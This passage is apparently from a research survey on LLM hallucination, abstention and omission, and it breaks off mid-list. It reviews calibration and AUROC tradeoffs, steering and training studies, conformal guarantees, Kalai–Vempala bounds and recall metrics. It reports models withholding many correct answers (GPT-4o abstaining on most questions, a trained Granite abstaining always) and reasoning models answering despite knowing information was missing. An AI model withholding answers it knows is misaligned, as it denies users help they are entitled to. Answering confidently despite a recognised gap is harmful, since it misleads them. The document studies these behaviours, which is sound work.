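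Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, estimate how many correct answers are withheld when confidence scores are more realistic. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. Its AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers, so the user would get 36 right answers per 100 questions instead of 75.

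| AUROC | Right answers discarded to cut errors from 25% to 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | About 28% |
| 0.95 or higher | Less than 5% |

Abstaining withholds correct answers because right and wrong answers often have the same confidence, as all of D's do. No threshold can separate them, so preventing the errors means withholding the right answers too. If every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one, the system could withhold all the errors without losing any right answers.

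In the research that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. One study averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, and another found that GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, reached only 0.68 to 0.72 on claims in biographies. At these values, a developer who wanted very few errors would have to withhold between a quarter and a half of the model's correct answers. Yona and colleagues call this loss a "utility tax" and argue that developers are often unwilling to accept it, so their models keep guessing.

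They conjecture that models may never separate truths from errors perfectly, and that most past gains in factual accuracy came from models knowing more facts, not from better recognizing what they don't know. The evidence that current models fall short at this separation is fairly strong, but it doesn't show that future models must. They acknowledge the opposing view that models contain a usable signal of truth that current methods fail to extract, but doubt that this signal covers every obscure fact.

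They also want researchers to publish the whole curve showing how many correct answers a model keeps at each error rate. A developer can report fewer hallucinations just by raising the confidence threshold for answering, which moves the model along its existing curve. A real improvement keeps more correct answers at the same error rate.

### Hedging instead of silence

Yona and colleagues propose that a model give the doubtful answer and express its doubt instead of abstaining. They define a hallucination as an error stated without suitable qualification, so a wrong answer marked as a guess is not a hallucination. The wording should match how likely the model is to contradict itself if asked again, which they call faithful uncertainty. Hedging every answer equally, as D in effect does, would not meet this standard.

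Yona and colleagues argue that faithful uncertainty is feasible because it requires only that a model's words match its internal state. A model can detect that its confidence in an answer is 60% and word the answer accordingly, even if it cannot determine whether the answer is true. But a model that is confident in a wrong answer will state it without a hedge. Yona and colleagues call these cases honest mistakes and expect only better knowledge to reduce them.

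The new definition lowers the number of hallucinations but not the number of false statements. A user who can tolerate an error rate of at most 5% must still discard the hedged answers, and so loses the same correct answers that abstaining would have withheld. Hedging helps because it lets the user decide whether to discard them, which is C's advantage over B.

Some users may prefer decisive answers and see frequent hedging as incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can express doubt about a single date or line of code instead of the whole response. They add that systems that can search the web can also use awareness of their uncertainty to determine when a search is worthwhile and how far to trust the results.

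### Whether confidence drives abstention

All of this assumes that models abstain because their confidence is low. They might instead have learned to decline questions that look difficult, regardless of whether they know the answers. In March 2026, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this in four phases, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice.

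In the first phase, models had to pick one of four answers, and the researchers calculated confidence from the token probabilities. In the second, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Every question had a right answer among the options, but the prompt warned that some might not and advised the model to be "safe than sorry". These are the results for GPT-4o:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
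|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option to abstain | 63.7% | 36.3% | – | 63.7% |
| With the option | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69.1% |

When given the option to abstain, GPT-4o withheld more than half of its right answers, and its precision rose by only about five points. It withheld about 15 right answers for every ten errors it avoided. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of these questions, so a simple threshold on them would probably have been a much better way to choose which questions to answer. That AUROC is above the range that Yona and colleagues report, perhaps because some of the wrong answer choices were plainly unrelated to the question.

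GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would decline in the second. A ten-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and at a confidence of about 77% the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. In a statistical model with all the predictors, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant outside information.

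A correlation could still have another cause, so in the third phase the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They first recorded this activity on 25 questions where the model strongly favored an answer over abstaining and on 25 where it favored one only weakly. They averaged the activity over each set and took the difference as a direction. They then shifted the activity one way or the other along that direction while the model processed 500 other questions.

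The model abstained 28.2% of the time without this steering, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. The researchers attribute about 67% of the effect to confidence moving between the answers and the option to abstain, and 26% to a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

This is good evidence that an internal signal controls abstention, but the signal may not be confidence alone. The researchers chose the 50 questions partly by how much probability the model gave to the abstention option, so steering may have pushed the model directly toward or away from that option. The second phase is less open to this objection because its confidence figures were measured before the model had the option to abstain.

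Steering also had a much larger effect on how often Gemma answered than on how well it chose which questions to answer. Coverage rose from 33.5% to 93% between the two steering extremes, while precision fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. About half of the extra answers were right, so the model had been withholding about as many right answers as wrong ones.

In the last phase, the prompt told models to abstain when their confidence fell below a stated threshold, from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but much more often than instructed. At 80% confidence, it abstained half the time even when the threshold was only about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, and the researchers had to try 20 rewordings to find one that worked well. Writing a threshold into a prompt is therefore an unreliable way to set an error rate.

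### Training models to abstain

Training can reward a model for abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r points for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so answering scores more than abstaining only if p is above (1 + r)/2. The results below are for multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100%.

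| Model | Reward for abstaining (r) | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B | Before training | – | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| | 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| | 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 4B | Before training | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| | 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
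| | 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

At a reward of 0.3, Qwen made 17 fewer errors per 100 questions and gave 17 fewer right answers. Granite stopped answering altogether, which its accuracy may explain. If a model is right less than half the time and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, its average chance of being right is below 50% on every question. When answering scores better than abstaining only above a 50% chance, the model scores best by abstaining every time.

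Jha and colleagues also report "abstention recall", the number of abstentions divided by abstentions plus wrong answers. Unlike the recall defined earlier, it doesn't check whether an abstention was justified, so the silent version of Granite scores 100%. Differences of a few points in the table mean little because the test set had only about 100 questions.

On open-ended math problems, Granite never abstained after the same training. Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers a model produces, and Granite almost never produced "I don't know". When Jha and colleagues first trained it on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know", it learned to abstain. Compared with the untrained model, errors fell from 54% to 26%, but right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

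The other approach leaves the answering model alone and trains a separate selector to judge its answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026). They collected four candidate answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained the selector to predict that mark from the question and the answer. For the comparison filter, they asked the original model whether its answer was true and recalibrated the resulting probability.

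These are the outcomes on 2,000 new trivia questions, averaged over confidence thresholds of 65% and 85% and calculated from the coverage and error rates in the paper:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| Reinforcement learning (best of four versions) | 21.5% | 6.1% | 72.4% |
| Recalibrated filter | 15.6% | 4.6% | 79.8% |
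| Learned selector | 26.4% | 4.5% | 69.1% |

The selector raised coverage from the filter's 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among given answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. It gave about 11 more correct answers per 100 questions, with almost the same number of errors. This is the kind of improvement Yona and colleagues ask for. Discrimination also improved, with AUROC rising from 0.78 to 0.85, while refitting the original score on the same training labels gained nothing.

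Terven and colleagues tried several versions of the reinforcement learning, and the differences between them were inconclusive. They point to a difficulty like the one with Granite. Training compares several responses to the same question, and if none of them abstains, raising the penalty for errors lowers every reward by the same amount. The responses still compare the same way, so the model learns nothing about when to abstain.

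The gains carried over only partly to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. The selector answered 9.5% of them and got 43% of those answers wrong. It did better than the filter, but always abstaining beat both on a score that penalized errors according to the threshold. Some of the errors came from strict grading, since 40 of the 150 responses reviewed were correct but marked wrong. With those grades corrected, the selector scored close to always abstaining but not clearly above it.

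A selector can also use the model's internal activity. Nguyen and colleagues found a set of components, typically about 5% of those in each model, that influenced the choice between answering and abstaining. Components that favored answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favored abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the choice. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components made the right choice 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own preference.

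Most of the improvement came from a drop in false abstention, from 32.0% to 12.7%. If answerable and unanswerable questions were equally common, as the figures suggest, false commitment fell only from about 30% to 25%. The study covers questions that cannot be answered from the available information, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would detect ordinary factual errors.

### Whether reasoning training harms abstention

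*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models tend to answer questions that lack essential information, though they could in principle notice the gap and decline. The benchmark combines 20 sets of questions covering six reasons to abstain: no known answer, a false premise, outdated information, a matter of opinion, missing context or unclear intent. One question gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. A model that asks for the weight is counted as abstaining.

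Researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Training for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on math and science questions, which such training emphasizes, and the models often invented information missing from those questions. One of the two, s1.1, became more accurate when it could write longer reasoning, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort.

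Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one family of open models after each stage of training. Learning from example responses and from human preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check then reduced abstention. The researchers suspect that rewarding definite, correct answers teaches models to give definite answers to everything. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. A prompt describing when to abstain helped without causing many more needless abstentions.

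*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) extended the comparison to six pairs of open models. The gap between answering well and abstaining well was again larger in the reasoning versions, even though the prompt included a warning that information might be missing. The models also did worse than 83 people who judged a sample of the same kinds of questions, though the people only had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable".

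The models often answered even when their reasoning had identified the problem. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the reasoning mentioned missing information within roughly its first quarter. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models can recognize internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. This helps explain how reasoning models can abstain less even when their stated confidence is better calibrated, as it was for several models in the LifeEval study. Training can preserve signs of doubt while weakening their influence on the final answer.

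If so, the harm should be partly reversible. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four models with a reward for correct answers and correct abstentions, and a penalty for reasoning that continued after the first mention of missing information. Abstention recall rose by 0.175 on average, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03. A reward that simply penalized length lowered that accuracy by 0.09.

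*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports better abstention in two small Qwen models after ten training steps on a single problem with a missing premise. Their internal detection of missing premises didn't change, but they answered despite it much less often. Such gains may not carry over widely, since *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to teach abstention by example worked poorly in new subjects. The comparisons also rely on open models of at most 70 billion parameters, so they don't show that the leading models of late 2026 have the same weakness.

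### What conformal abstention guarantees

Conformal abstention sets the threshold so that errors stay below a chosen limit on average, whatever model produced the answers. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use agreement among repeated samples as the confidence score. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect n questions with known answers, and record the model's answer and confidence score for each.
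2. For each possible threshold λ, compute L(λ), the share of all n questions on which the model would give a wrong answer. An abstention counts as no error.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which n/(n + 1) × L(λ) + 1/(n + 1) is no higher than the limit α.

The added 1/(n + 1) allows for a possible error on the next question. With 99 questions and a limit of 5%, at most four wrong answers may pass the threshold. With fewer than 19 questions, no threshold can meet that limit.

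The system is guaranteed to have at most an α chance of answering a new question wrongly, averaged over the possible sets of test questions. The guarantee requires the new question and the test questions to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the system then abstains more.

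A limit on the chance of giving a wrong answer is weaker than it may sound. It covers all questions, including those on which the system abstains, while a user cares about the error rate among the answers they see. The two are related by

error rate among given answers = chance of giving a wrong answer / coverage.

Because the limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, a system that always abstains meets any limit, and one that answers only 10% of questions could meet a 5% limit with half of its answers wrong. Ignoring the small correction for sample size, a 10% limit would let system C give its 40 confident answers and about 17 others. About ten of those 57 answers, or roughly 18%, would be wrong.

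Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues bound the chance of a wrong answer over all questions because their proof needs a quantity that never rises as the threshold for answering rises. A higher threshold can remove wrong answers but not add them, so this chance can't increase. The error rate among the answers given can rise if most of the answers removed were right. Geifman and El-Yaniv bound that rate, and their bound holds with a chosen probability such as 99.9%, but they assume that examples are drawn independently from one source.

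Both guarantees can fail when the questions differ from those used for calibration. Terven and colleagues' filter had no formal guarantee, but it shows how far accuracy can fall. They calibrated it on trivia and set it to give an answer only when the estimated chance of being right was above 65%. Under the same strict grading, 77% of its answers to new trivia questions were right, but only 37% of its answers to the search-engine questions were.

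## Whether a model that never states falsehoods must be incomplete

Selective systems withhold some right answers because their confidence doesn't fully separate right answers from wrong ones. Theorists have studied whether errors would remain even if the training text contained no falsehoods. The best-known result, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), uses "calibration" in a different sense from practitioners who improve calibration to reduce hallucination, so both can be right despite the apparent contradiction.

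### Two meanings of calibration

Practitioners usually use "calibration" to describe the confidence attached to an answer, but Kalai and Vempala apply it to the probabilities with which a model produces statements. They say a model has generative calibration if the statements it produces with a given probability are, on average, equally common in natural text.

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "Anna Keller was born on", and its training text never gave her birthday. The best prediction assigns each date a probability of about 1/365, which matches the date's chance of being right. But a pretrained model writes by sampling from its probabilities, so it will produce a date, and that date will be wrong about 364 times out of 365.

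An assistant with the same knowledge could say "I don't know", or give a date and state 0.3% confidence in it. That confidence would be calibrated in the sense practitioners use, which they want because it helps a system decide when to withhold an answer. A pretrained model that only continues text has no step for deciding this.

Generative calibration also differs from calibration of token probabilities. Kalai and Vempala give the example of old trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it. These models were well calibrated word by word, but they wrote mostly gibberish, so they rarely produced a plausible falsehood.

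### Why producing valid statements is harder than recognizing them

Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues generalized the result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and then in a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Their proof starts from a simpler task, telling valid statements from false ones, which they call the is-it-valid problem:

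1. Take a set of plausible statements and divide it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The number of statements in each is |V| and |E|.
2. Make a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text used for training, and half are errors picked evenly at random from E.
3. Use the language model to classify each item. If the model would produce the statement with a probability above 1/|E|, label it valid. Otherwise, label it an error.
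4. Work out the share of items with the wrong label. This is err_iiv.

The probability that the model produces a false statement, err, then satisfies

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The last term, δ, measures generative miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the 1/|E| threshold and how often those statements occur in the source text.

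Suppose the source text states the birthdays of 100 people equally often, and the training sample includes 80 of them. A calibrated model produces each of those 80 birthdays 1% of the time. It spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 7,300 possible birthday statements about the other 20 people, so each statement has a probability of 1/36,500.

There are 36,400 false statements in all, so these probabilities fall just below the threshold, and the classifier labels all 7,300 statements as errors. It is wrong about the 20 true ones, which make up 10% of the test. With δ at zero, the bound is 0.20 − 0.003, or about 19.7%. The model's error rate is 19.9%, since nearly all its guesses are false.

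The factor of two follows from the half-and-half test. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model produces that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. If the classifier rejects valid statements, the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. But a calibrated model has to produce the statements the classifier rejects as often as they occur in the source text, so the rest of their probability goes to false ones.

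Pretraining keeps δ small because it minimizes a loss, the average of −log(probability) over the training texts. If a model produced the statements above the threshold too often, multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly below 1 and rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1 would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss under this change equals δ in size. If training has reached a minimum, and the model is flexible enough to make such a change, δ must be close to zero.

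This is a weak form of calibration because it involves only one threshold. Even a model that had learned nothing and gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero, so the bound doesn't require unusually good calibration.

### Facts that appear only once

This applies most clearly to arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the publication date of *The Shining*, which a model has to learn from text that states it. In arithmetic, by contrast, a model can learn the rule and apply it to sums it has never seen.

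Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many arbitrary facts a model has missed. The share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of a person's birthday, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays the model hasn't seen. A calibrated pretrained model should therefore give a false birthday at least about 20% of the time.

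The full theorem has some correction terms. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, N is the number of examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, here 364. With a billion examples and δ at zero, a 20% share guarantees an error rate of about 19%. With a million, it guarantees less than 8%, and with 10,000 it guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also assume that questions come up as often as they do in the training data, though they expect more errors if that isn't so.

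The bound varies with the type of fact. Texts mention national capitals over and over, so the share of facts that appear only once is close to zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Birthdays given only in an obituary are at the other extreme. Errors in academic references are harder to explain, because even an uncited paper usually appears on several websites, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles. That would be a separate cause of error, which a database could fix.

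Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't stop a calibrated model from guessing. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that repeats the facts it has seen. On a question it hasn't seen answered, it abstains as often as the source text does and otherwise picks one of the possible answers at random, with equal probability. If people write "I don't know" in reply to half of such questions, the model still guesses on the other half, because its abstention rate reflects how often the writers lacked an answer and has little to do with gaps in its own training. This model's error rate is very close to the lower bound for calibrated models, so nobody could prove a much higher bound that holds for all of them.

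The original proof by Kalai and Vempala relies on assumptions about the facts a model hasn't seen. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, notes that one version of their bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large compared with the number of unseen statements per true fact. Adding the assumption that all unseen statements have the same expected probability of appearing removes this limitation, but real facts may not satisfy it. For example, Kalai and Vempala exclude the case of someone who eats the same lunch every day, which makes unseen lunches predictable.

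### A test on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether one-off facts and calibration affect hallucination as the theory predicts. They first trained simple models that predict each item in a film record from the item before it. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, false records rose from about 0% to about 50% of the models' output. A perfectly calibrated model would have had to come close to 100%. These models could stay lower because their miscalibration also rose, and the theory subtracts miscalibration from its lower bound on hallucination.

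They then trained four small language models on invented biographies. In one experiment with T5-Small, about 28% of the facts were one-off. Late in training, they repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times. This made the model's probabilities less calibrated, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, while the accuracy of a model trained without the repetition kept improving slowly.

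The direction of the effect supports the theory, but its size varied widely. In the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of most current language models, early repetition reduced hallucination by only 8% to 10%, and late repetition increased it. Miao and Kearns also found that the numerical relationship differed between types of model, so they treated the bound as a guide and did not test it strictly.

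Repetition shifts probability toward facts the model has learned firmly and away from its guesses. Miao and Kearns warn that the model may then bring up the repeated facts too often. The model could therefore state fewer falsehoods but produce a narrower range of output, which is a different kind of loss from abstaining.

### How a model can avoid false statements

Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean hallucination is inevitable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The bound permits this because the system's δ is large. In the birthday example, a system that gave the 80 known birthdays and abstained on the other 20 would have a δ of 0.20, since it would output "I don't know" a fifth of the time and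 that response never appears in the source text. The bound would then allow an error rate of zero.

Such a system can still attach well-calibrated confidence to its answers. These are four possible systems with the same knowledge, each asked once about all 100 people:

| On the 20 unknown birthdays | Stated confidence | Generative miscalibration (δ) | False answers | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
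| Guesses | 100% on every answer | 0 | About 20 | 0.20 |
| Guesses | 100% on known birthdays, 0.3% on guesses | 0 | About 20 | 0 |
| Abstains | 100% on known birthdays | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstains | 60% on known birthdays | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |

A model can have one kind of calibration without the other. When Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", they mean the generative kind, so their claim is no argument against accurate confidence figures. GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning is weak evidence for their point, because OpenAI measured it on multiple-choice options. Kalai and Vempala, who reprint the result, acknowledge that this measure differs from the calibration in their theorem.

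The third system in the table gives every birthday it knows and no false ones. It abstains only when it doesn't know the answer, so its abstentions don't count against completeness. A model that could recognize exactly what it knew would therefore be complete without stating falsehoods. Real models recognize what they know only imperfectly, and the theorem doesn't address that case.

### Consistency and breadth

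Other results concern what a model can learn from valid examples alone, without reference to calibration. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024), a language is any infinite set of strings, such as all the true statements on some subject. An algorithm has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, one of which is the true language. An opponent reveals the true language's strings one at a time, in any order, and must eventually reveal every one. After each string, the algorithm produces one of its own, without being told whether it is valid. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, all the strings it produces are valid and new.

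Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every such list. This was surprising because earlier work by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that, for most interesting lists, no algorithm can reliably identify the true language. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines how the algorithm avoids that problem. The algorithm keeps a series of candidates that fit all the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and produces strings from a late member of the series. The true language eventually joins the series, and every candidate after it is contained in it, so the output is valid.

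The disadvantage is that the output may come from only a small part of the true language. In a simplified version of one of their examples, one candidate language contains all whole numbers, including negative ones, and each of the others contains some whole number and every whole number above it.

Suppose the true language is either all whole numbers or all whole numbers from some starting point up, and the examples so far are −3, 5 and 8. Producing 9 is safe, because every language that fits the examples contains it. Producing −4 or anything lower is a mistake if the language starts at −3. An algorithm that never goes below the lowest example makes no mistakes, but if the language is all whole numbers, it always leaves out infinitely many of them. More examples don't remove the risk of going lower, because the language could start at any new lowest example too.

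Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that this conflict is general. They call an algorithm consistent if, as the examples accumulate, the chance that it can produce anything invalid goes to zero. It has breadth if the chance that it can produce every unseen valid string goes to one. No algorithm in a large class can have both properties when the list of possible languages is one from which no algorithm can work out the true language. The class includes every system that writes one token at a time, even one that can call other programs.

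Allowing the algorithm to miss a finite number of valid strings doesn't help, provided its range of output eventually stops changing. Kalavasis and colleagues report that Charikar and Pabbaraju later found a list on which no algorithm of any kind can achieve both properties. But Kleinberg and Wei designed an algorithm that eventually makes no errors and still covers a substantial part of the language. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) instead allows some errors and requires breadth to be timely. In that setting, an algorithm can make hallucinations rare but can't eliminate them.

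In this setting, then, a model that never states falsehoods must leave some truths out. That limits its breadth, which is the range of truths it could ever state. Completeness is different because it depends on what a particular user needed. A model that can never state some obscure fact lacks breadth even if nobody asks about it, and a model with full breadth can still omit a vital warning from an answer about a drug.

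The standard of consistency is also stricter than users need. A single false statement violates it, even if the model would produce that statement only once in a trillion answers. Kalai and Vempala note that most language models give every possible string some probability, so it is more useful to ask how often they produce false statements.

The impossibility depends on learning from valid examples only. If the examples also include strings marked as invalid, both properties are achievable for every list. In the example with whole numbers, one invalid number would show that the language isn't all whole numbers. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as a theoretical reason for post-training with human feedback, which shows a model what not to say. But human feedback covers only a small sample of possible errors, far less than the proof requires.

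### Models that search, reason and abstain

The is-it-valid bound holds for any system that produces text with definite probabilities, including one that searches the web. But it guarantees errors only if δ is small, and the reason to expect a small δ applies to pretraining. Post-training changes how often a model produces each statement, so the rare-fact theorem can't predict the error rate of a finished assistant, though it explains well where many false statements come from.

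Search weakens the link between rare facts and errors, because a system can look up a birthday that its training text never mentioned. Reasoning can't supply a stranger's birthday, but it helps when a model has the information it needs and lacks a method for using it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The letters were in the question, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted correctly by spelling the word out.

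A model that can search still sometimes needs to abstain. Some people's birthdays are in no public source, and a search can return nothing useful or pages that disagree. The model then has to guess or say that it doesn't know, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the usual way of grading models still rewards guessing.

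## Omissions in long answers

Coverage can be used to measure completeness on short questions, but it is too coarse for a report, a summary or medical advice. A system that summarizes each of 100 medical consultations has 100% coverage, even if it leaves a penicillin allergy out of half the summaries that should mention one. An abstention shows the user that something is missing, but a fluent summary gives no sign that the allergy was left out.

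### Precision and recall for claims

To evaluate a long answer, researchers split it into short claims that each state one fact. They check each claim against a source such as Wikipedia, and the share of claims that the source supports is the answer's precision. In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues introduced an influential version of this method, called FActScore, and applied it to biographies.

Precision takes no account of what an answer leaves out. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues published LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that call for long answers, and combined precision with a simple kind of recall. They set a target number of facts, K. If an answer makes C claims and the source supports S of them, then

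- precision = S / C
- recall at K = S / K, with a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is low if either of them is low. Here are three answers with K set to 20:

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with some errors | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Short, with no errors | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
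| The short answer plus 12 guesses, half of them right | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The guesses add six false claims to an answer that had none, yet its score rises. Until an answer reaches K supported claims, F1@K equals 2S / (C + K), where S is the number of supported claims and C is the total number of claims. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being right is more than half the current score. For the short answer, that threshold is 29%, so adding a claim can raise the expected score even when the claim is more likely wrong than right.

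This recall measure also counts facts regardless of whether the user needed them. An answer about a drug could get full marks for 20 true statements about the drug's history without mentioning that it is dangerous in pregnancy. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) also objects to the choice of K. Jerry Wei and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that a group of models produced, so it reflects how much those models write. The right number depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants.

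### Counting the facts that matter

Another way to measure omissions is to list the facts that a good answer should contain and calculate recall, the share of them that the answer covers. The comprehensiveness measure of Dejl and colleagues does this. *LongRecall* (2025) explains that matching claims to reference facts is difficult because several claims may convey a fact only in combination, and an answer with 30 claims has more than a billion possible combinations.

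Because some facts matter more than others, Jafari and colleagues weight recall by importance. They have a language model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to between 0 and 1 and combine them into an importance score. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts an answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts. If four facts have importance scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, an answer that misses only the first has an ordinary recall of 75% but a weighted recall of 50%.

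Jafari and colleagues tested six models on three sets of prompts and concluded that models do much better on precision than on recall. Their figures show this clearly for two of the sets, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Precision was low on all three sets, at 6% to 14% for biographies, partly because even true claims counted against a model if the retrieved pages didn't mention them.

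Writing more did not reliably make answers more complete. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims per reference fact and covered 44.4% of the facts. GPT-4o-mini made 5.2 claims per reference fact and covered 42.6%, and its precision was ten points higher.

In medicine, experts can list what a complete answer should include. For *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 29 physicians reviewed 4,249 possible actions in 100 real cases that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. They rated the harm of taking each unsuitable action and of omitting each suitable one. A model's completeness is the share of cases in which it recommends every action whose omission would cause at least moderate harm. A later version of the benchmark instead uses weighted recall, with weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe harm.

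A reference can itself be incomplete. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 98 clinician-written notes that researchers use as references for judging AI-written ones. Every note differed in some important way from the transcript of its consultation. The notes came from two collections, which averaged 10.7 and 7.1 such differences per note. An AI summary that included a fact the clinician had forgotten would get no credit for it when scored against that clinician's note.

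### Retreat into vagueness

A model can also leave information out by making a claim less specific. If a bridge opened in 1994, "in the 1990s" is also true, but it is safer and less informative because it would be true of nine other years as well. Precision counts either version as one supported claim, so a model could improve its precision by being vague about everything. A strict recall measure would count the year as missing. Jafari and colleagues count a fact as covered only if a careful reader with only the answer would be confident of it, and nobody could get 1994 from "in the 1990s".

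Vagueness is a form of partial abstention, and it can be the right choice. If a reader only wants to know whether a bridge predates a 2005 safety standard, "built in the 1990s" is precise enough. It also doesn't depend on how the reader interprets a hedge such as "possibly 1994".

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, treat a vague claim as a set of possible answers. "In 1994" allows one year, "in the 1990s" allows ten, and "I don't know" allows every year. Their method widens the set until the claim is safe enough:

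1. Sample 100 answers to a question from the model, group those that mean the same thing and count each group.
2. Start with the most common answer and add others one group or a few at a time, beginning with those closest in meaning. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often.
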